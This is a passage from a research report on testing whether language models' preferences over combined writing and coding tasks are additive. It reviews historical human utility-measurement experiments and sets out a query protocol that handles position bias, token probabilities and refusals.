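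Measuring the size of a violation instead is difficult with choices alone. In the failing ranking, giving A and X the value 0, B and Y 0.2, and C and Z 0.5 turns the three troublesome choices into exact ties and gets all the others right. So an additive function can come as close as possible to fitting the choices without quite fitting them, and this would be true however strong the model's preferences were in those three choices, if strength of preference means anything here.

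Repeated choices give more information. Suppose the model chose AY over BX in 55 per cent of trials, BZ over CY in 60 per cent and CX over AZ in 95 per cent. The smallest change that would reconcile these rates with additivity is to lower the 55 per cent to 50, a change of five percentage points. If there were 20 trials, 55 per cent would be 11 of them, and a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 20 flips 41 per cent of the time, so we would have little reason to reject additivity. If all three rates were 95 per cent, the smallest change would be 45 points, and random error would be a poor explanation.

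Caradonna collects a different kind of data. For each pair, he asks which option the chooser prefers and how much of some extra good, such as money, would make the other option equally attractive. If package q needs $2 to match p, and r needs $3 to match q, then r should need $5 to match p. When the answers don't add up, his method finds the closest set of consistent answers by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered points. The method is quick to compute and can show how much of the misfit comes from each assumption in a theory. But it assumes that more of the extra good is always better, that enough of it can make up for any difference, and that adding the same amount to both options never changes the choice between them. These assumptions are reasonable for people and money, but it is less clear what the extra good should be for a language model.

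### Statistical tests

A likelihood comparison fits two random-utility models to the same choices and tests whether the more flexible one improves the fit by more than chance would explain. After we fix the zero points, the additive Bradley–Terry model has four free numbers for our nine packages. The alternative adds four *interaction terms*, which let each combination of tasks be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. It has eight free numbers, enough to give every package its own score. If the additive model is correct, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the interaction terms exceeds 9.5 only 5 per cent of the time in large samples, so a value above 9.5 is evidence of interaction.

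This test uses more of the data than the linear program, but it also assumes that the answers are independent and that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry curve. Under these assumptions, if utility is additive, the odds of the three choices in our balanced set must multiply to 1. If the model chooses AY over BX and BZ over CY 60 per cent of the time each, it must choose CX over AZ 31 per cent of the time. Without the assumptions about noise, an additive utility function requires only that this last figure be below 50 per cent. Given enough trials, a model with the squared totals from the first section will therefore fail the likelihood test even though its ranking is additive. An experimenter can check whether the fitted interaction terms change the order of any packages in a way that breaks a cancellation condition. If they don't, stretching the scale can remove the interaction.

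The comparison also relies on the flexible model fitting the choices, and the results of Chawla and colleagues cast doubt on that. If neither model fits well, we may not learn much about additivity from knowing which one fits better.

A Bayesian test of order constraints makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. Each of the 36 pairs has its own unknown choice probability, with all values between 0 and 1 treated as equally likely at the start. The observed choices are then used to calculate the probability that the majority choices fit an additive function. Dividing this by the same probability calculated before seeing the data gives the *Bayes factor*, which measures how much the data favour additivity over the unrestricted alternative. George Karabatsos developed tests of this kind for cancellation conditions in the early 2000s, and Clintin Davis-Stober published a non-Bayesian version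 in 2009. These tests still assume that each pair has a fixed choice probability and that the trials are independent.

All of these methods can go wrong if the model switches between several additive functions. Suppose it uses each of the three functions in the table of repairs a third of the time. Each function matches two of the three choices in the balanced set, so the model makes each of those choices two thirds of the time. The three functions give the same answers on the other 33 comparisons. The majority choices therefore form the failing ranking, even though every answer came from an additive function. An experimenter who saw only the majority choices would be right to conclude that no single additive function describes them, but wrong to infer that the model's utilities interact.

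### How hard the test is to pass

Passing a test is informative only if a chooser without an additive utility function would probably fail it. The *power* of the test is the probability that such a chooser fails, which depends on how the chooser makes its choices.

Only 1,296 of the 362,880 rankings of nine packages are additive, so a model that ranked them at random would fail the test 99.6 per cent of the time. But if the model respects independence and we already know the order of the writing tasks and of the coding tasks, only 42 rankings remain, and 36 of them are additive. A model that picked one of these 42 at random would pass 86 per cent of the time, so the test has a power of only 14 per cent against this alternative.

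In the 1970s, psychologists including Arbuckle and Larimer made counts of this kind to find out how often data would satisfy the cancellation conditions by chance. Mallows and Vanderbei ran the linear program on every ranking that satisfies independence, for several table sizes. The middle columns below show their counts, which fix the order of the levels. For the last column, we multiply the number of additive rankings by the number of ways to order the levels and compare the result with the total number of possible rankings.

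| Levels | Satisfy independence | Also additive | Share | Additive share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% | 1 in 280 |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% | 1 in 700,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% | 1 in 63 million |

The choice of alternative hypothesis also limits how strongly a Bayesian test can favour additivity. The starting assumptions above make every ranking equally likely before the data are seen. Even a perfect result on the three-by-three table can multiply the odds of additivity by at most 280 if the alternative is any ranking at all, and by at most 42/36, or about 1.17, if the alternative is a ranking that satisfies independence with this order of levels. More repetitions won't raise these limits. A three-by-three table can therefore refute additivity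 but adds very little support for it when independence is already well established.

More levels help, but if either component has only two, a test of additivity adds nothing to a test of independence. Araujo and colleagues prove that when both components have at least three levels, the fraction of rankings satisfying independence that are also additive shrinks towards zero as the table grows.

An experimenter who checks only independence and double cancellation can accept rankings that are not additive. In the 4 × 4 table, 17,364 of the rankings that satisfy independence are not additive. Double cancellation rules out 16,432 of them and misses 932, so about one in eight of the 7,592 rankings that pass both checks fits no additive function. Mallows and Vanderbei found that two further patterns of four choices, with their reversals, accounted for all the missed rankings in the tables up to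 3 × 5 and 4 × 4. The 3 × 6 table required eight more patterns.

A language model is unlikely to rank packages at random, however, and the test's power against more realistic alternatives can be very different. For example, the test has no power against a model that multiplies positive values instead of adding them. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums without changing their order, so an additive model could make exactly the same choices between packages.

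The test can also miss a bonus for one particular combination. Take the additive function from the start of the report, with A, B and C worth 6, 3 and 0 and X, Y and Z worth 5, 1 and 0. Suppose the model gives BY a bonus on top of its total of 4. If the bonus is 2.5, BY overtakes both CX and AZ, but another additive function fits the new ranking, with values of 5.5, 4 and 0 for the writing tasks and 5, 2 and 0 for the coding tasks. The test detects the bonus only when it exceeds 3, the difference between A and B, because BY then ranks above AY, which violates independence.

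An experimenter should therefore write down the kinds of departure that matter, such as a bonus for matching tasks, simulate choosers that have them, and count how often the planned test detects them. The simulation should include errors, because a larger table gives the model more chances to make them. Sixteen packages make 120 pairs, and at an error rate of 5 per cent, a perfectly additive model would answer all 120 correctly about once in 500 attempts. The larger table is still better for distinguishing additive from merely independent rankings, but it needs repeated questions and a test that allows for some mistakes. If the order of the levels is known, the experimenter should repeat the pairs that trade one component off against the other, because independence determines the answers to the rest. There are nine such trade-off pairs in the three-by-three table and 36 in the four-by-four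 table.

### Exact tests as a measure of rationality

Most studies of rationality in language models check a few selected properties, so a model that passes might fail another check. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) argues that representation theorems solve this problem. Under such a theorem, choices meet certain conditions if and only if some objective of a given kind could have produced them. If a model's answers meet all the conditions, no further test of the same answers can reject that standard of rationality.

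Andrews's argument also applies to additive packages, though he does not discuss them. If the linear program finds values for the six tasks that fit all 36 choices, there is no need to check those choices against longer cancellation conditions. This guarantee covers only the choices in the data. Adding a seventh task or rewording the questions could still produce a contradiction.

His own examples are theorems about probabilities, purchases and investments. For probabilities, the standard is de Finetti's, under which a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent. Someone could sell the model two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and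 pays out $1 either way. A linear program finds the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, here five cents, and the profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. The investment example, which uses a theorem by Echenique and Saito, is closer to ours. The theorem's condition concerns lists of payoffs in which every possible state of the world appears equally often on both sides, and a linear program can test it too.

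Andrews proposes two uses for such measures. An evaluator could generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and report the size of the violation as a score. A developer could also add the violation to the training objective as a penalty, to push the model towards consistency. Neither use requires human judgements about the right answers. Thorough tests need too many questions to be practical with people, but this is less of an obstacle with a model if each answer takes little compute. He recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because a model playing a weather forecaster has no reason to agree with one playing an investor. Within a batch, he would still vary the wording and count any contradictions that result.

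A training penalty should change gradually as the answers improve. One index for purchases measures how far budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. It changes smoothly but can miss a violation when a rejected purchase cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem, under conditions that include spending the whole budget. Another index, the amount of money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices, never misses a violation but can jump after a tiny change in the answers. For additive packages, the number of percentage points needed to repair the choice rates would make a smooth penalty, but it is as hard to compute as the smallest number of reversals.

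Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every consistency condition and still have a terrible objective, so he wants these penalties to supplement other training signals. He also warns that the choice of standard matters. Expected utility, for instance, rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference we might want a cautious system to have.

This warning applies more strongly to additivity because, as we saw with the shoes and gloves, rationality doesn't require it. If a developer penalised every departure from additivity, training would push the model to ignore how tasks help or hinder each other. The model might learn to choose an essay on sorting algorithms and a program that draws waves, even though the essay and a sorting routine would have been more useful together.

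## What finite-measurement experiments found in people

In the 1950s, researchers began to test finite measurement theories on people, using imaginary job applicants and small bets.

### Sixteen job applicants

In Adams and Fagot's experiment, people played an employer choosing between applicants, each with one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people. The levels compared an applicant with everyone who held a similar job, so "high" meant above the 75th percentile and "low" meant below the 25th. The 16 possible applicants made 120 pairs.

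Most of the 120 choices reveal little about additivity. In 48 pairs, the two applicants are equal in either intelligence or skill with people, and in another 36, one applicant is better in both. Almost any employer would pick the abler applicant in these 84 pairs. Additivity matters in the other 36 pairs, where one applicant is more intelligent and the other is better with people.

Adams and Fagot's 1959 article, which reports a test of the theory, has a simpler example. Alice's father is buying her a Ford, and she can choose blue or yellow, convertible or not. The article treats this as a choice with two components. Because each component has only two levels, the example can test only independence, which makes it a weaker test than the 16 applicants.

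When a person's choices fit no additive function, Adams and Fagot thought the theory probably needs revision if the misfit follows a regular pattern, but a misfit that looks random may be measurement error. A person may fail to notice a very small difference in utility, just as a balance may fail to tip when two weights are nearly equal. People also lose concentration. Adams and Fagot knew of no strict rule for choosing between the two explanations.

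Whether people's judgments count as additive can depend on the standard used. Fischer (1976), in *Multidimensional utility models for risky and riskless choice*, had people evaluate 27 hypothetical job offers, once on a rating scale and once in a format that involved risk. Additive statistical models approximated every subject's answers very closely, but half the subjects departed from additivity by more than chance would explain, and some departed substantially.

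A close approximation is a weak result because many of the choices are easy to predict. Suppose an employer picks the abler applicant in the 84 easy pairs and tosses a coin in the 36 trade-offs. An additive function that ranks higher levels above lower ones will predict about 102 of the 120 choices, or 85 per cent, even though this employer has no consistent way of trading intelligence against ability to handle people.

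### Building equal steps of utility

Another way to test additivity uses bets. Davidson and Suppes set out the theory in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, following a strategy that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested. (Davidson, also a philosopher, later drew on Ramsey for a theory of how to work out what a person means, believes and wants, which Rabinowicz discusses in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*.)

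First, the experimenter needs an event that the subject considers as likely to happen as not. Suppose a die has ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Write (x, y) for a bet that pays x if ZOJ comes up and y if ZEJ does. A subject who thought ZOJ more likely would want the larger prize on ZOJ. So if the subject is indifferent between (x, y) and (y, x) whatever the prizes, we can treat the two syllables as equally likely in the subject's view.

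A subject who maximises expected utility then values (x, y) at half the sum of u(x) and u(y). We can drop the half because it doesn't affect any comparison. The bet now has the same structure as a package of two tasks, with the same utility function for both components.

The second step is to find amounts of money that are equally spaced in utility. The scale needs a zero and a unit, so the experimenter assigns a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and a utility of 1 to winning 6 cents. The experimenter then adjusts four more amounts, P, Q, R and S, one after another, until the subject is indifferent:

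| The subject is indifferent between | Utility of the new amount |
|---|---|
| (6¢, P) and a certain loss of 4¢ | u(P) = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| (Q, P) and (6¢, −4¢) | u(Q) = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 |
| (Q, R) and (6¢, P) | u(R) = 1 − 3 − 3 = −5 |
| (S, R) and (6¢, −4¢) | u(S) = 1 − 1 + 5 = 5 |

In order, the amounts R, P, −4¢, 6¢, Q and S have utilities of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5.

None of this tests the theory yet, because almost anyone who prefers more money to less will become indifferent at some amount in each row, whether or not they maximise expected utility. The third step is to offer new comparisons whose results follow from the spacing. For example, the subject should be indifferent between (6¢, R) and (−4¢, P), because 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. We can also derive this without the numbers by swapping the two sides of the second row, adding it to the first and third rows, and cancelling whatever appears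 on both sides, which leaves u(6¢) + u(R) = u(−4¢) + u(P). The check is therefore a cancellation condition, and if a subject fails it, no utility function can fit all four answers.

This method gives a nearly unique scale because the experimenter adjusts the money until the subject is indifferent, and each such tie fixes the utility of one more amount. The only remaining uncertainty comes from working in whole cents.

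Davidson and Suppes prove that five equally spaced outcomes are enough for a scale that is unique except for its unit and zero point. Their proof doesn't compare bets with certain outcomes, since a love or dislike of gambling could distort those comparisons. Five outcomes have four gaps between them, which we can number 1 to 4 in order. We can compare two gaps using bets alone if the gaps don't share an outcome, so we can compare gap 1 with gap 3, gap 1 with gap 4, and gap 2 with gap 4. If all three pairs match, all four gaps are equal. Four outcomes have only three gaps, and we could compare only the first with the third, so the middle gap could be any size.

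### Students who gambled their wages

*Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) reports a trial of the method on 19 male students. The experimenters had hired the students to staple papers for a dollar an hour, then offered to let them gamble with two hours' wages instead. A student who lost everything would have to staple for the remaining time without pay. The students didn't know that the experimenters had promised the employment office that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

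Even the first step, finding two outcomes that people treated as equally likely, was difficult. Most students in the pilot studies favored heads or tails on a coin, and odd or even numbers on a die. The experimenters eventually ordered special dice marked with nonsense syllables, such as ZOJ and ZEJ. All 19 students treated these syllables as equally likely to within one cent, choosing whichever bet offered an extra cent regardless of which syllable it paid on.

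The students had to pick one of the two bets, so the experimenters looked for the amount at which a student switched. For example, a student might choose (12¢, −17¢) over (6¢, −11¢), but choose (6¢, −11¢) over (12¢, −18¢). The student would then be indifferent at some loss between 17 and 18 cents. Each amount was therefore measured as a range, and the ranges tended to widen because later amounts depended on earlier ones. To check the scale, the experimenters measured a new range for an amount already on it, and the student passed if the new range contained the old one.

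Fifteen of the 19 students passed every check. Here are the amounts for one of them, beside those for someone who values every cent equally:

| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One student** | −18¢ to −15¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ |
| **Every cent equal** | −24¢ | −14¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |

Only three of the 15 had ranges consistent with valuing every cent equally. For the others, the theory's predictions differed from those of a rule of choosing the bet with the higher average payout. For example, the student in the table chose between (−4¢, x) and (6¢, 11¢). The first bet has the higher average payout only if x is more than 21 cents, but the student's utilities predicted a switch to it between 14 and 18 cents, and the student did switch in that range.

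Two of the four students who failed had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and Davidson and colleagues later thought it was a mistake to persuade them. The other two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

The test was easier to pass than a pass rate of 15 out of 19 suggests. The first row of the method compares a bet with a certain loss, so a student who enjoys gambling may accept a value of P that is too low. If the first check failed, as it did for about a third of the students, the experimenters changed P by a cent, found the later amounts again and repeated the check. For those students, the first check helped to set the scale, so only the three remaining checks tested it. The experimenters also left out five other checks that involved a certain outcome. Wide ranges made the checks easier to pass too. For one student, the amount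 with a utility of −5 could be anything from a loss of 7 cents to a loss of 18 cents.

Davidson and colleagues also recognised a problem with basing each offer on the student's earlier answers. The experimenter had to calculate during the session and knew which answer would support the theory, and students could notice that the experimenter was searching for the point at which they would switch.

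The method also works only if the options come in very fine steps. An experimenter can change a bet by one cent but can't find a writing task at exactly the required point on the scale. *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) describes a different experiment, which measured the utility of nonmonetary outcomes and used it to predict further choices. Adams and Fagot thought the linear-programming approach could be adapted to their own theory. *Decision Making* (Davidson, Suppes and Siegel, 1957) is a book that presents theories of this kind and experiments designed to test them.

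### Separating probability from utility

Davidson and colleagues also used the utility scales to measure how likely a student thought an event was. They made a die that could land on only four sides, so each side had a one in four chance. If a student is indifferent between two bets on one of these sides, and we know the utilities of the four prizes, the only unknown is the probability the student gives that side.

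If probability and utility are separate, the measured probability shouldn't depend on the prizes. The experimenters measured it three times for each of seven students, using different prizes each time. Each measurement gave a range. One student's ranges were 0.23 to 0.36, 0.16 to 0.32 and 0.13 to 0.27, so any probability from 0.23 to 0.27 was consistent with all three. The three ranges overlapped for five of the seven students. For four of those five, the probability was below the true value of 0.25.

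We can test the same separation with a table like the one for our nine packages, with probabilities in the rows and prizes in the columns. Each cell is a gamble that pays a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing. If we give "nothing" a utility of zero, the value of the gamble is s(p) × u(x), where s(p) is the weight the person gives to the probability. A product of positive values passes the same tests as a sum, so the ranking of the gambles must satisfy every cancellation condition.

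The psychologist Amos Tversky carried out a test of this kind in 1967. Prisoners put prices on gambles, and their prices mostly fitted the additive form. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tversky, Amos*, his earlier dissertation combined an analysis of the conditions for psychological measurement with an experimental test of expected utility.

This is evidence that the weight people give to a probability doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But each gamble pays at most one prize, so the result doesn't show whether two prizes together are worth the sum of their separate values. It also doesn't show that people use the true probabilities, because the test allows s(p) to be any increasing function.

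### Choices that change during testing

These tests assume that a person's preferences stay the same throughout. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start from the observation that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again, even when the circumstances seem the same.

In pilot studies by Davidson and colleagues, several wins or losses in a row made students more optimistic or pessimistic, and they then answered the same offers differently. In the main part of the experiment, the students therefore made all their choices before rolling the dice for any of them. Under these conditions, they almost always repeated their choices within a session.

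Eight students took the test again after a few days or weeks, and three of them reproduced their first results exactly. Two of the others came back a third time and reproduced their second results exactly. The experimenters could compare 48 ranges from all the repeat sessions with earlier ones. Forty-two overlapped, including 23 that were identical. Four of the six that didn't overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with the language.

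Davidson later described another experiment, in which people chose between the same pairs of options over several sessions. Their choices became more consistent, although nobody rewarded them for consistency or told them how they were doing. He concluded that merely making choices can change later ones.

This could be because people had fixed preferences all along and made fewer mistakes as they became familiar with the options, or because they had no settled preference between some of the options at first and formed one by choosing. Both explanations predict a consistent ranking in the last session, but the early sessions could help to tell them apart. If people were only making mistakes, their final ranking should usually match the majority of their early answers. If they were forming preferences, it might depend on accidents such as which pairs they saw first, so two people who were at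 first unsure about the same options could end up with different rankings.

If people do form preferences this way, repeating the questions averages out errors but may also help create the preferences the experimenter is trying to measure. Discarding early answers as practice has a similar effect, because it leaves only the choices people made after they had settled down. Davidson and colleagues discarded early answers for a few students who were confused at the start, but only when testing whether the syllables were equally likely.

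### How often people pass

In the best count we have of people passing an exact test, 15 of 19 students passed the checks on equal spacing. The students chose between simple bets for real money in a single session and did not learn the results until the end. Davidson and colleagues treated each student as a separate experiment and did not try to sample a population, so the count is not an estimate of how many people in general would pass.

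The students must have made few mistakes. Most of them answered more than 50 questions in this part of the experiment, and with an error rate of 5 per cent, only about one student in 13 would answer 50 without a mistake. Some mistakes could have gone unnoticed because the ranges were wide, but the method made no other allowance for them. However, in an earlier experiment that used more complicated bets and ran over several months, Mosteller and Nogee found that people's answers varied. They treated a person as indifferent to a bet if the person accepted it half the time. Davidson and colleagues thought this was a more realistic way to treat indifference, but it made it hard to say exactly what would count as passing the test.

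Fischer's job offers are closer to our packages of tasks, because each offer combines several attributes. An additive model came close to the answers of all his subjects, but half of them departed significantly from additivity. So a chooser whose answers are nearly additive but fail a statistical test does no worse than half of the people in his study.

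## Putting the questions to a language model

We can describe two of the nine packages to a language model in a short prompt, number them 1 and 2, and ask it to reply with only the number of the one it would rather work on. The answer can depend on things other than the packages, such as which one comes first, so we need to ask about each pair many times.

### A protocol for nine packages

The questions come in three parts:

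| Part | Versions | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 pairs × 2 orders × 5 wordings × 5 samples | 1,800 |
| Trade-off pairs | 9 pairs × 2 orders × 15 new wordings × 5 samples | 1,350 |
| Identical packages | 9 packages × 5 wordings × 5 samples | 225 |
| **Total** | | **3,375** |

The first part gives 50 answers for each pair. If they clearly violate independence, no additive utility function fits and we can stop. Otherwise, they show how the model ranks the writing tasks and how it ranks the coding tasks. These rankings identify the nine pairs in which one package has the preferred writing task and the other has the preferred coding task. The second part repeats only these nine pairs, in new wordings, because independence and transitivity determine the choices in the others. The third part offers the model two copies of the same package, which shows how strongly it favours a position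 or a label when nothing else differs.

We ask each question in a new conversation so that no answer can influence a later one. We keep the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are) the same throughout. We use a temperature of 1, at which the model draws each *token* (a word or piece of a word) with the probability it has computed. At zero, it would always produce the most probable next token, so repeating a question would give almost no new information.

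We then run the linear program on the majority choices for each wording separately and on the choices from all the wordings together. If each wording gives an additive ranking but the combined choices don't, the model may be using a different additive function for each wording.

A model can answer the protocol's queries quickly. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 11,528 queries to eight models in 102 minutes. At that rate, our protocol would take half an hour, and a version for a four-by-four table, with 11,800 queries, would take less than two hours.

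### Choosing the packages

The tasks should be close enough in value to make the trade-offs difficult. If the writing task affects the model's choices far more than the coding task does, the model will choose the better writing task in all nine trade-offs. An additive function will fit, but we will learn very little about how the model combines the two. A short pilot can reveal this problem, and the experimenter can then replace some of the tasks.

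Surface features can also make the test too easy to pass. If the model picks the package with the shorter description, its choices fit an additive function perfectly, because the length of a description is the sum of the lengths of its two parts. The descriptions should therefore have equal lengths, or their lengths should vary between wordings so that the same package doesn't always have the shorter description.

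The theory assumes that each package is already divided into components, but the model reads the package as a single piece of text. It may treat an essay on sorting algorithms and a sorting routine as one project. The test is still valid, because it is supposed to detect packages that are worth more than the sum of their parts. It helps to include a second set of packages in which the writing and coding tasks are unrelated. If the model's choices violate additivity only when the tasks are related, the model is probably responding to the connection between them.

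We also need to decide what "A, then X" means. If the model does both tasks in one conversation, the finished essay is still part of its input when it starts on the code, where it might help or distract. If two separate copies do the tasks, the essay can't affect the work on the code. These are different options, so the prompt should specify which one is on offer. It should also specify what happens to the rejected package, because the model might otherwise choose as if someone else will do that work anyway.

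Finally, the choice can be hypothetical or real. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which reports experiments with a simple two-player game, treats it as an open question whether a model experiences such a task as hypothetical. The difference can matter for people. Holt and Laury, whom the paper cites, found that larger payoffs made people more cautious when the money was real, but not when it was hypothetical. Wang and colleagues had their models start on the task they picked, but carrying out 3,375 packages would take much more work than asking about them. One way to reduce the work is to tell the model, truthfully, that one choice in 20 will lead to the actual work, and then continue only those conversations, which makes about 170 packages. However, the model may not believe what it is told.

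### Sampled answers and token probabilities

Our protocol estimates how often a model chooses each package by counting its answers. With some models, we can read the probabilities directly. A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token it could produce next. If token i has logit u(i) and the temperature is τ, the model produces it with probability

P(i) = e^(u(i)/τ) / Σ e^(u(j)/τ),

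where the sum covers all the tokens j in the model's vocabulary.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that this formula is exactly a random-utility model, in which the logits are the fixed utilities and the temperature sets the size of the random noise. If we consider only the two answer labels and set the temperature to 1, we get the Bradley–Terry model, with the logits as its scores.

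This is true of any prompt and any model that works this way, so it is not evidence of stable preferences. The logits belong to the labels in one particular prompt, so the label for AY could have a high logit when the alternative is BX and a low one when somebody rewords the question. Experiments are needed to find out whether an option keeps its utility from one prompt to the next.

Buchanan and Foster tested this with 12 models, none of which reasoned before answering. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven models with publicly available weights, they read the logits. For most of the commercial models they had to sample answers, asking each question 20 to 50 times. They scored every model on six conditions, with 1 as a perfect score:

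| Condition | Requirement | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model names one of the options | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Choices between three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 |
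| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed with the presentation. The low scores in the last row are a reason to offer only two packages at a time.

None of the six conditions tests additivity. The last one concerns adding an option to the menu, whereas independence in our sense concerns the components of an option. But Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function to the choices:

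V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. This function is additive, because we can split it into a part that depends only on μ and a part that depends only on σ. All 12 models came out as risk-averse. For the seven with public weights, the function explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps. These figures come from pairs selected to make the estimates precise, and for pairs drawn at random the range was 48 to 71 per cent. As with Fischer's job offers, a close fit can hide violations of additivity. Buchanan and Foster assumed an additive function and did not test it against the alternatives, though the linear program could be run on choices like theirs.

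Reading probabilities replaces many samples with one query, so the first part of our protocol would need 360 queries instead of 1,800. It also distinguishes a 51 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one without sampling error.

However, the first token may not be the answer. According to *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), the model may begin with a phrase such as "I believe", or with a valid label that isn't meant as one, such as an "A" that just starts a sentence. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which, when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answers were more robust to reordering the options. The probabilities can also vary when a question is repeated. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT scored the same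 piece of research several times, and the probabilities sometimes differed even between identical responses.

Refusals create a further problem. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) calculates probabilities for "yes" and "no" by discarding all other tokens, including the "As" that opens "As an AI model I cannot". Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of starting a refusal, a 4 per cent chance of answering "1" and a 1 per cent chance of answering "2". If we discarded the refusals, we would record an 80 per cent preference for the first package.

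If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each answer depends on the reasoning that came before it, so we can't read off a single probability. We therefore use complete, sampled answers as the main data and token probabilities as a check where they are available.

### Position bias and ties

Nine of Buchanan and Foster's 12 models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. When choosing between two identical portfolios, these models gave their favoured label more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. This bias is harmless when the options are the same, but it also decided some choices between different portfolios. The seven models with public weights never picked the same position in both orders when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so for 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk, and for 42 per cent of pairs with equal estimated utilities.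 Position bias therefore most affects the trade-off pairs that matter most for testing additivity.

The size of the bias varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analyses experiments in which models chose between two texts, and finds that the model chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in some runs and 92 per cent in others. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the order changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B.

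*PerSo* (2026) is more reassuring, since 12 of its 15 models chose the first option between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. But a model with an overall rate near one half can still show large position effects on individual pairs, if it favours the first option in some and the second in others. In Buchanan and Foster's data, Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on average in one set of portfolio pairs and the second in another.

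According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step. Buchanan and Foster tried step-by-step reasoning with four models. Relative to how strongly each model responded to differences in utility, the bias grew in all four and roughly tripled for Llama 3.1 8B.

Presenting both orders helps. Suppose that AY's logit is 0.4 higher than BX's, and that coming first adds 1 to a package's logit. The model then chooses AY 80 per cent of the time when AY is first and 35 per cent when it is second. The average is 58 per cent, which correctly puts AY ahead. The average falls on the correct side of 50 per cent as long as the advantage of coming first is the same in both orders. Swapping the packages also swaps their labels, so averaging removes both position and label bias, but it can't separate them.

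If the model always picks the first package, the average is exactly 50 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as an expression of indifference in a forced choice, much as a person who doesn't care might always say "the first one". Buchanan and Foster's figures fit this interpretation, since position mattered most when the utilities were close. But an average of 50 per cent can also come from a model that strongly prefers AY in some wordings and BX in others, so we should look at the separate rates before concluding that the model is indifferent.

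We enter a pair in the linear program only if its average differs from 50 per cent by more than chance would plausibly explain. We leave out the other pairs because a finite number of forced choices can't establish an exact tie. Leaving pairs out makes the test easier to pass, so we should report how many of the nine trade-offs remained. The calculation must also allow for repeated prompts, because if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 50 answers from ten prompts contain no more information than ten answers.

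We could instead let the model answer "no preference", but where this option appears in the list may also affect the model's choice. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in questions about social bias. On 7.8 per cent of the questions, this change alone made the model switch between answering and abstaining.

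### Refusals

In our protocol, we count a reply that doesn't name exactly one package as a refusal, and we don't ask again. If a model usually refuses, repeating the question until it answers would record a rare response as its typical one. A pair enters the analysis only if at least 80 per cent of the replies in each order name exactly one package. This threshold is arbitrary, but the experimenter should fix it in advance.

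Refusals can be common. In Hung's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63 per cent of the time and refused outright in 18 per cent of cases. Many of the questions were about the model's own shutdown or loss of memory, so ordinary writing and coding tasks should cause fewer refusals. If they don't, the missing pairs could bias the result, because a model that answered the easy comparisons but refused the difficult trade-offs would still pass the test.

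### How much depends on the question

Rewording a question can change how a model trades one component against another. Buchanan and Foster's estimate of risk aversion for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when they presented the portfolios in a compact list. For Gemma 4 31B, the estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried.

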